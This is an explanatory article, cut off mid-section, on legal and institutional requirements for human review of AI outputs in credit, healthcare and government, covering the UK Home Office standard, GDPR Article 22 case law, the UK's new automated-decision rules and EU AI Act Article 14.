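# Human review requirements for AI-generated outputs in finance, healthcare and government

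## What a human review requirement is

A human review requirement is a rule that a person must examine an AI system's output and have the power to change or reject it. Regulators, courts and government departments have written such rules for credit, medicine, welfare benefits and computer code. Human review is one part of human oversight, which covers any arrangement for people to monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system. The rules use similar terms but differ in who must review the output, what the reviewer must do, and when.

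One of the plainest human review requirements is in *SEGAS-00020 Use AI* (2026), an internal standard for software engineers at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. It requires a person to review and approve AI-assisted output before it reaches production, meaning the live systems that people depend on. Anyone writing a rule like this has to answer five questions.

| Question | The Home Office's answer |
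|---|---|
| Which output? | Any code or other output made with AI help, with no threshold of risk |
| Which person? | "Suitably qualified and experienced people" |
| At what moment? | Before the code reaches production, usually through code review and testing |
| With what power? | Approval, without which the output may not go live |
| With what record? | A visible mark on each AI-assisted change, and evidence of how people reviewed, validated and approved it |

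The standard makes clear when approval must happen, but not who should give it. The department does not define "suitably qualified", and nothing in the standard requires the approver to be someone other than the engineer who prompted the tool. The approver's power is also more limited than it appears. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, a 2026 paper on checking whether AI systems are reliable, recommends stating whether a reviewer may correct a result, reject it, approve continued operation or stop the system. A reviewer who can only reject individual outputs cannot shut down a tool that keeps making the same mistake.

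It can be hard to decide which outputs a review requirement covers. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for allocating humanitarian aid, lets software rank households and build a queue for human review, but the software "may not reject anyone on its own". This prevents automatic refusals, though a household at the bottom of the queue may still get nothing if the aid runs out first. Whether that household's ranking needs review depends on how the requirement defines an output.

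### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually describe the human reviewer's position in relation to a loop, a metaphor from control engineering, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to a machine. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that a decision about a loan or a patient has no such return path. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" lets suppliers suggest safety without stating what the human does, much as "greenwashing" suggests environmental virtue.

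*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) keeps the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but defines them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution. The paper calls this involvement constitutive and compares it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but they can prevent, change or override it. The paper calls this corrective and compares it to a switch. The practical test is whether the output still goes ahead when the person does nothing, which happens only if they are on the loop.

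A well-known scale of automation puts only one step between a computer that acts once a human approves and one that gives the human a limited time to veto. But if the reviewer is off sick, no decisions go through under the first arrangement, and all of them do under the second.

Baum and Laux describe a form of breast screening that puts a person in the loop. Software flags likely abnormalities on a mammogram, but only a radiologist decides whether to recommend more tests, after looking at the image and considering the patient's history.

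Suppose a lender's software grants small loans by itself while a credit officer watches the approvals and can cancel one before the money is sent. The officer is on the loop for these loans, but would be in the loop for larger loans if those had to wait for the officer's signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining the two types of review in this way, with individual approval above a set value or where the people affected are vulnerable.

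Humans are out of the loop when an output takes effect without anyone approving it or being able to intervene first. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. The system flagged claimants and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check. It then charged them with fraud and, when no answer came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these automated fraud findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer had been involved, 44 per cent were wrong, which is still a terrible result. Part of the gap may reflect which cases went to a reviewer, since this was not an experiment.

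Whether a human is "in the loop" depends on where the decision begins and ends. A bank officer may sign every loan but have no part in producing the credit scores behind them, which come from a credit bureau's software. The EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

Human involvement also differs in its timing. Baum and Laux divide corrective involvement into synchronous (someone watches and can intervene at once), asynchronous (someone reads the logs each week and adjusts the system) and anticipatory (someone sets limits in advance and revises them later). Only the synchronous form can change the current decision. Almost any system has a "human on the loop" in the loosest sense, because somebody can nearly always adjust its settings eventually. A claimant or a patient therefore learns very little from the phrase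 until the organisation states which form it means.

The labels also don't measure the quality of the review. A process that requires a person's signature has a human in the loop even if that person signs carelessly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approving every case turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario involving Avola, a Dutch decision-support tool for caseworkers, who have the final say. A failed check leaves out-of-date personal data in a case, and the caseworker misses it because they have come to think that the tool merely applies the law. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

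### The system, the output and the contested decision

"Human review" can refer to an examination of three different things, and rules and public statements often run them together.

A bank that validates a credit model before using it is reviewing the system. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the US Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies, describes this review for statistical models and for AI that is neither generative nor agentic. Experts test the model's design and assumptions and compare its estimates with actual outcomes. They generally do this before the model is first used, but a bank with an urgent business need may use it earlier, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

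The Home Office rule concerns each output before it takes effect. So does the radiologist's reading of a mammogram.

Review of a contested decision comes later still, and only if someone asks for it. UK data protection law moved toward this kind of review on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the law had generally banned wholly automated decisions with significant effects, allowing only narrow exceptions, and that new provisions replaced the ban with a more permissive scheme that relies on safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls the new scheme "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). Output review still matters under the same law, because a decision does not count as wholly automated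 if a person can genuinely influence it before it takes effect.

These reviews catch different faults. Validation can show that a model misjudges a whole class of borrowers, but not that one applicant's file contains somebody else's debts. A reviewer reading that file might notice the debts but could not see the pattern across ten thousand other files. Only people who know that a decision exists and have time to fight it can use a right to contest. Many of the claimants in Michigan, for example, never saw the questionnaire. Doing one of these reviews therefore does not replace the others, even if an organisation's policy calls them all "human review".

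### What follows from a breach

A document's title does not reliably show whether it is legally binding. More than 4,000 standards support UK product regulation, for example, and UKAS (2023), the national accreditation body, says that firms must comply with the regulation but that the standards are voluntary.

Statute binds everyone within its scope, and a public authority can punish a breach. The legal publisher Chambers warns that employers without adequate safeguards risk enforcement action and fines under the UK provisions on automated decisions. The EU AI Act, a regulation with the force of statute in every member state, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which carry its strictest duties short of a ban. Those duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment,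 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. The date for systems embedded in products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), the leasing industry's European federation. A lender without effective human oversight in December 2026 would not breach the Act's oversight duty, but it may well breach data protection law.

Binding technical rules rank below statutes and fill in their detail. Bodies with legal power to make rules write them, and they carry their own sanctions. One procedural example is the Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), which the court adopted with generative AI in mind. Anyone who signs a court filing now vouches that the legal authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate, and judges may sanction a signer who is wrong. On its face, the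 rule makes signers responsible for the result, so having checked diligently is no defence if they missed an error.

Supervisory guidance sets out what a regulator expects but is not law. The Federal Reserve's guidance states explicitly that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. According to a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank can therefore skip validation without penalty unless this results in such a violation or practice. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published as a draft for consultation on 31 March, is instead guidance on a statute, and interprets duties that Parliament has already imposed. A firm that disregards it risks breaking the law if the ICO's reading of the statute is right.

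An internal standard binds the people who work for the organisation that wrote it, and writing "MUST" in capitals does not extend it to anyone else. The *Development standards* of the UKHSA, the UK's public health agency, define "MUST" as mandatory unless someone formally approves an exception. At the Home Office, engineering leadership approves each standard, and the department's engineering site lists a way for teams to assess their own compliance as future work. A form on a Home Office development site asks whether a codebase passes the human approval rule, with the options yes, no and not applicable. The AI standard specifies no penalty. A team that ignores it answers to its managers, and a supplier that ignores it faces whatever consequences its contract provides.

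### What the review is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a policymaker might want a person in the loop. Some, such as slowing a system down or preserving jobs, have nothing to do with improving decisions. Three groups of reasons are most relevant to the rules for finance, healthcare and government.

The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues distinguish factual mistakes from outputs that are right in general but wrong for a particular case. For example, software that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, so its estimate would be wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. They also include correcting bias, where an output accurately follows statistics shaped by past injustice. After a class action over MIDAS, Michigan committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud, which relies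 on that person to catch errors.

A separate argument for human review rests on dignity and the right to be heard. Its strong version holds that letting a machine decide something important about a person treats that person as an object, and that a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. The weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, values human reviewers because they listen to circumstances the data left out, give reasons, and make it possible to argue back. This version is also easier to turn into a rule, because an outsider can check whether anyone listened or gave reasons.

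Review can also make a named person responsible. Crootof and colleagues accept this where the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise, the law may end up punishing the nearest human for a design fault. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a reviewer who absorbs blame to protect the system and its builders, as the front of a car absorbs a crash to protect the driver. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) raises a similar concern from the technical side. It finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail in ways the human could not control, and urges lawmakers to avoid scapegoating.

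A single review can succeed at one of these purposes and fail at another. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a case in Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, a lawyer had filed a petition full of false citations. He told the judges that he normally had AI software research and draft a document, then verified every citation and revised the text. He said he had done so this time, but had then made his final edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's first draft. The judges held that this did not excuse him and referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline.

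The requirement made one person answerable for the document by requiring a signature, but it failed twice to catch errors. The false citations reached the court, and the lawyer's later corrected draft still left out settled law that had been against him since at least 1979. More careful reading might have prevented the second failure but not the first. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, uses the case to argue for tying each approval to a specific version of a document, so that any later change to what the reviewer checked is visible.

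## Meaningful involvement: when a decision stops being automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about people that software makes by itself. It applies to banks, hospitals and most government offices. The article does not require human review, but it does not apply when a person has real influence over each decision. Otherwise, the organisation must fit within one of three exceptions. Organisations therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much their staff do, and courts and regulators have had to work out how to tell whether a reviewer influenced a decision or only signed it off.

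### The elements of Article 22

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, that the article applies only if three conditions are all met: there must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly. It relied on recital 71 in the law's explanatory preamble, which gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or status, such as the loss of a welfare benefit. Refusing a loan may not change the applicant's legal rights, but it affects the applicant significantly enough to be covered, whereas a film recommendation normally would not.

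Article 22 describes a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, which sounds like something people have to claim. The CJEU held that it is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. An automated decision is lawful only if:

- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
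- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide the same rights. An organisation that uses health data or other sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion, in an automated decision also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A hospital that wants software alone to decide who gets a treatment will therefore find Article 22 harder to satisfy than a lender.

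Human intervention of this kind comes too late to take a decision outside Article 22. A lender whose staff look at a refusal only when the applicant complains is still making automated decisions, even if they look very carefully. (EU consumer credit law gives borrowers a separate right to human intervention.)

### When a credit score is the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

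The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on the score, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that the article could apply only to the lender. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the lender's decision counted, the agency would owe applicants no explanation, and the lender generally would not have the information to give one.

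Credit scoring remained lawful after the ruling, but SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. German law on scoring might have supplied one, but the referring court doubted this because the law regulated the use of scores, not their production.

Involving a person at the bank may therefore not stop a decision from counting as automated. If a loan officer signs every refusal but the refusals nearly always follow the agency's score, the agency has still made an automated decision. The judges did not ask what the officers read or how long they spent on each file.

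According to a critique on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023), the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. The same score could therefore be a decision if a bank follows it almost automatically, but only information if the bank weighs it against payslips and rent. The agency cannot tell from its own records how a bank uses the score. Agreement with the score is also an imperfect sign of deference, since a careful officer would agree with an accurate score most of the time.

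In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the credit agency must explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may meet this requirement, but handing over a complex formula does not. An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

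The court linked this explanation to the right to contest, because people can hardly argue with a refusal if they don't know what produced it. An employee who reconsiders the refusal needs much the same information.

### Telling a reviewer from a signature

Neither judgment settles how much human involvement stops a decision being solely automated. The usual test comes from non-binding guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in February 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In the guidelines' example, decisions remain solely automated when someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result.

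This test is stricter than asking whether a person is in the loop. If a clerk in the loop must sign each refusal and has no practical freedom to withhold the signature, the refusal is still solely automated under the 2018 guidelines. Baum and Laux accept that, besides causal position, a person needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. They also distinguish Article 22 from the oversight duty in Article 14 of the AI Act.

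Similarly, a supervisor's power to veto a decision probably does not take that decision outside Article 22 if the supervisor never looked at it. In that case, the software reached the result alone, and the supervisor can hardly have considered the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of reasoning to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and argued that staff at its Kraków office had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal judges found that the human involvement was not much more than "a purely symbolic act", because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side.

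Uber had people in the process but lost because it could not prove that they had made a difference. A log showing that an employee clicked "confirm" would have proved little. The ruling does not bind courts outside the Netherlands, but it suggests that an organisation should be able to show who reviewed the case, what they knew, what they looked at and whether they heard from the person affected.

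The same court's ruling on Ola, another ride-hailing company, dealt more with what drivers could find out. The court required Ola to explain how its software used fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles to allocate rides.

### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

Article 22 still has its original wording in December 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing it in the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU laws on data. The omnibus's data protection part is not yet law, and it is separate from the amendment that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

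The Commission's version would list the cases in which organisations may take automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this abandons the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also loosen the contract exception. At present, a lender whose staff could assess an application may struggle to argue that automation is "necessary" for the contract. Under the proposal, it would not matter that a person could have made the decision.

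Member states have discussed a compromise. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a draft by the country then chairing the talks, describes a text that keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions. But under a recital in the draft, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could also be made without software. Lenders would therefore still get much of the flexibility the Commission wanted to give them.

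The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Talks between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament expected to reach one in February. That now looks optimistic, because the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December that Parliament's negotiations had paused after a split in its largest political group, the centre-right EPP.

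### The UK's replacement rules

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. As Erskine-Fox notes, the new articles do not apply to decisions taken before 5 February 2026.

The Act, unlike the EU text, defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify when involvement counts as meaningful and when it does not.

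If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must provide four safeguards. It must:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let them make representations;
- let them obtain human intervention; and
- let them contest the decision.

The older approach still applies to sensitive data, such as health data. Software alone may not make a significant decision that relies even partly on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision or a narrower public interest condition applies. Automated decisions in healthcare and disability benefits therefore remain much more tightly restricted than most credit decisions.

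The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. For them, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An unused opportunity would be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, which supports the view that a bank or government department cannot rely on a veto that nobody exercises.

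The ICO interprets the general test in its draft guidance of March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The law firm Wiggin notes that the draft defines "decision" broadly. According to Chambers, the ICO expects involvement to be active and genuine, which means a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change the outcome. This is close to the EU's 2018 test but adds an explicit requirement about timing. The ICO plans to build on the guidance in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

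The ICO's evidence suggests that human review at many organisations would not count as meaningful involvement. A&O Shearman reported that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's draft impact assessment (May 2026) also cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. An employer that wrongly believes its recruiters are meaningfully involved has probably not set up the four safeguards.

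The ICO warned in October 2026 that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when AI acts autonomously, according to *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026). The warning leaves open what counts as meaningful human involvement. For example, an AI agent might gather an applicant's documents, choose which ones matter and draft a refusal for an employee to approve. The employee may have full authority to reject the draft but never see the document that would have justified doing so.

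### Three hard cases

Neither the EU nor the UK sets a minimum time for a review or a minimum rate of disagreement. Whether involvement is meaningful therefore depends heavily on the facts of each case, as three examples from lending show.

Suppose a clerk approves 400 credit scores in an eight-hour day. Even without breaks, that leaves 72 seconds for each. A clerk with full authority and good training may still not be able to consider the relevant data in that time. Seventy-two seconds might be enough for a small loan with a one-page file, but hardly for an application with six months of bank statements.

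The clerk's rate of disagreement with the model would not show whether the review was meaningful, because a low rate could mean either that the model is accurate or that the clerk has stopped reading. Better evidence would include whether the clerk opened the files, how long the clerk spent on borderline cases, and whether the clerk caught errors that a manager had planted. If the lender could not produce such evidence, a court following the Uber ruling would probably treat the approvals as symbolic.

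The origin of the score matters too. Under SCHUFA, an outside agency makes an automated decision if the lender nearly always follows its score, however diligent the clerk is. It is less clear whether that reasoning extends to a lender that calculates its own scores, because the judges were worried about a gap in protection that arises when an agency, a lender and an applicant are all involved.

A decision is easier to classify when the reviewer sees only the score. Even if she is experienced and has the authority to overrule the score, she has nothing to weigh it against. She can apply a cut-off, but software could do that equally well. The decision stays automated under the 2018 guidelines, and very probably under the UK test as well, since it rests entirely on profiling.

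The reviewer needs the application itself and whatever the applicant has said about it, not more time. She also needs to know enough about the score to notice when it rests on a mistake, though not necessarily the formula behind it. The kind of explanation the CJEU accepted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would be useful. If she knew that the applicant would have passed but for one unpaid bill, she could check whether the bill was theirs.

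Finally, suppose a person reviews every refusal while software grants approvals by itself. If the review is genuine and happens before the applicant hears the result, the refusals are not solely automated. The approvals are solely automated, and they count as significant decisions because a loan agreement creates legal obligations. Both Article 22 and the UK's general rules cover favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones. The lender therefore needs an exception for the approvals in the EU, probably contract or consent, and must offer the four safeguards in the UK. The UK's rules for law enforcement apply only to decisions with an adverse effect.

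An approval can also do harm. The software may approve a loan that the borrower cannot repay, or set a higher interest rate because of an error in the data. A reviewer who sees only refusals will catch neither mistake. The borrower can ask a person to review the decision, but has little reason to do so until the repayments become a problem.

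## Effective oversight: what the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

Under the GDPR, an organisation can stay outside Article 22 by giving a person real influence over each decision. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a system that scores borrowers is high-risk even if a loan officer always makes the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains, in its summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not change its classification. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

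The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to carry it out. Neither article applies until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

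Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design includes the "human-machine interface", meaning the screens, alerts and controls that an overseer uses. A provider could therefore breach the Act before anyone uses its product, for instance by selling a scoring tool that gives staff no way to enter a different decision.

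Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. For example, a caseworker may treat a fraud flag as proof when it should only prompt a closer look. Oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so it does not justify selling a badly tested model.

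Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build them into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A warning that an application contains unusual data would be a built-in measure. The deployer would enforce a limit on how long an officer can review cases without a break, but the provider must identify that measure before putting the system on the market.

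Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

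The item on automation bias covers only awareness. A provider could arguably satisfy it with a warning and some training material, even if reviewers still defer to the system after reading the warning. The usefulness of the stop button depends on whether the work can wait. A bank that halts its scoring system can make applicants wait a few days, but a hospital that halts its triage software still needs someone to prioritize the patients in its waiting room.

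Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover software that only confirms people are who they claim to be.

The two-person check does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are some of the uses in which a false match could do the most damage. Even so, Article 26 bars police who use such systems on recorded footage from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output.

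### The people a deployer must assign

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It sets no qualification, staffing ratio or minimum time per case, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. "Support" presumably includes enough time to do the job and managers who don't punish reviewers for slowing the queue.

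Since July 2026, providers and deployers of all AI systems have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 will be much stricter, requiring the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the competence they need.

Deployers may not realise that they are responsible for this part. An adviser writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a common belief among deployers that compliance is "the vendor's job". A vendor can supply an override button but can't authorise a junior loan officer to use it.

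### Monitoring instead of approval

Apart from the biometric rule, nothing in Article 14 requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect. It can therefore be enough for trained staff to monitor the system and intervene when needed.

The article requires overseers to be able to override the system, but also to monitor it and notice anomalies, which is hard if nobody is looking at it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), by Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, goes slightly too far in claiming that the article requires a human only to be able to override the system, not to be present.

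Baum and Laux argue that a well-run monitoring arrangement can protect people better than the human approval that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to demand. They describe an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and well placed to monitor a system and intervene, in order to reduce its risks substantially. An analyst who approves no cases but knows how the system fails and can halt it may therefore prevent far more harm than a clerk who approves every case.

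The argument is persuasive against rubber-stamping, its stated target, but it relies on a literal reading of Article 22 of the GDPR, under which the test is whether a human was present. Data protection authorities and the Amsterdam judges in the Uber case already check whether the human actually influenced the decision, so the GDPR and the AI Act are closer in practice than the comparison suggests. Monitoring, like model validation, can reveal a pattern across many cases but easily misses a mistake in one file.

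| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What matters | Whether a person really influenced this decision | Whether people can effectively oversee this system |
| Effect of involving a person | The decision falls outside the article | The system stays high-risk, and the involvement counts towards compliance |
| Monitoring without approval of each case | Leaves the decisions solely automated | Can be enough |
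| Main duty | On the organisation that takes the decision | On the provider, with the deployer's duties in Article 26 |
| Start date | May 2018 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules intact, so an organisation may have to satisfy both. A lender that refuses loan applications automatically but monitors the system very well could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still need one of the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

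The obvious objection to Article 14 is that nobody knows how good oversight has to be to count as "effective". If a bank's overseers catch six of every ten serious errors, the article gives no figure to compare this with. It also does not specify whether to compare their performance with the system running alone or with an experienced officer working without it. Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no agreed standard of "safe enough" and that the effectiveness of oversight depends on the technology, the individual and the setting.

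Bauer adds that a regulator can verify whether a deployer appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could overturn a bad result in practice. This ability also fades when a system works well, because the overseer rarely has to use it. If he is right, inspectors may end up checking training certificates instead of the ability itself.

A single threshold for every system would not make much sense, though. Missing four in ten errors might be tolerable if they are small errors in loan pricing, but not if they are heart attacks that triage software ranked as minor. Paragraph 3 of Article 14 allows for this by tying oversight to risk and context. But the article does not prescribe a test that would give a regulator results to judge, such as planting known errors and counting how many the overseers find.

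### Which uses are high-risk

A system can become high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)* reproduces in full. The second is through product law, which applies when the AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 6 Classification Rules for High-Risk AI Systems*). Many medical devices meet both of these conditions.

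The table combines these rules with examples from the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page that explains how it reads part of the list.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk under that heading |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Detecting financial fraud; valuing collateral |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health cover | Handling health insurance claims |
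| Public benefits and services | Judging eligibility; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits | Choosing which official handles an application |
| Migration | Assessing the risk a traveller poses; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications | Verifying travel documents |
| Emergencies | Classifying emergency calls; prioritising dispatch; patient triage | Transcribing calls without classifying them |
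| Medical devices | AI that is a device, or its safety component, if the device needs outside assessment | Devices that need no outside assessment |

Whether a fraud detection system is high-risk depends on which of the Act's categories it falls under. The Act excludes fraud detection from the credit category. The law firm William Fry points out that life and health insurance pricing has no such exclusion, so a pricing system that can also help detect fraud remains high-risk. In public benefits, the European Commission treats fraud flagging as high-risk, even where a human case handler takes over every flagged claim, because the flag can delay or suspend someone's benefits. A system like Michigan's MIDAS would therefore be high-risk in the EU, while a bank's fraud detector generally would not.

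Human review can still affect whether a borderline system counts as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. The Commission's examples include software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the official must review the relevant information in the reports. A chatbot that answers the official's legal questions about a particular claimant's eligibility is high-risk, even though the official remains responsible for the decision.

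The distinction between these two examples is weaker than it appears. If a summary leaves out a diagnosis, the official will find it only by reading the reports, and the main reason to buy the software is to save officials that reading. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it.

### The new dates and the missing guidance

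The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but did not change the text of Articles 14 or 26.

The regulation moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly, but left medical devices and diagnostic tests in the part where it does. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt further rules that may limit certain duties for products whose own legislation protects people equally well. Article 14 is among those duties, so a device maker's oversight duty might shrink. A hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversight under Article 26, which the Commission cannot limit with this power.

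If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. One lawfully sold unit also exempts later units of the same type and model. A bank could thus buy an unchanged scoring system in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, because the vendor sold the first copy in November 2027. The exemption has no end date except for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

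The European Union justified the postponement partly on the grounds that harmonised standards were late. A provider that follows these voluntary technical standards is legally presumed to comply once the EU has published references to them in the Official Journal. Without a standard for oversight, each provider has to make its own case that its design is effective.

Official guidance was also incomplete. On 19 May 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines, as Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) deal only with whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. The July regulation requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles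 14 and 26 but sets no deadline. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published its own guideline on Article 14, which may be useful to providers elsewhere but cannot settle what "effective" means across the EU.

### A bank and its vendor

If a vendor develops a credit-scoring system and sells it to a bank after December 2027, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The vendor has to make oversight possible, for example by showing officers which factors lowered a score, marking missing data, and letting them record a different decision. It would also need to provide a way to halt scoring and send new applications to a manual queue. Its instructions should explain where the score is unreliable, perhaps for people with a short credit history, and which checks the bank needs to organise itself.

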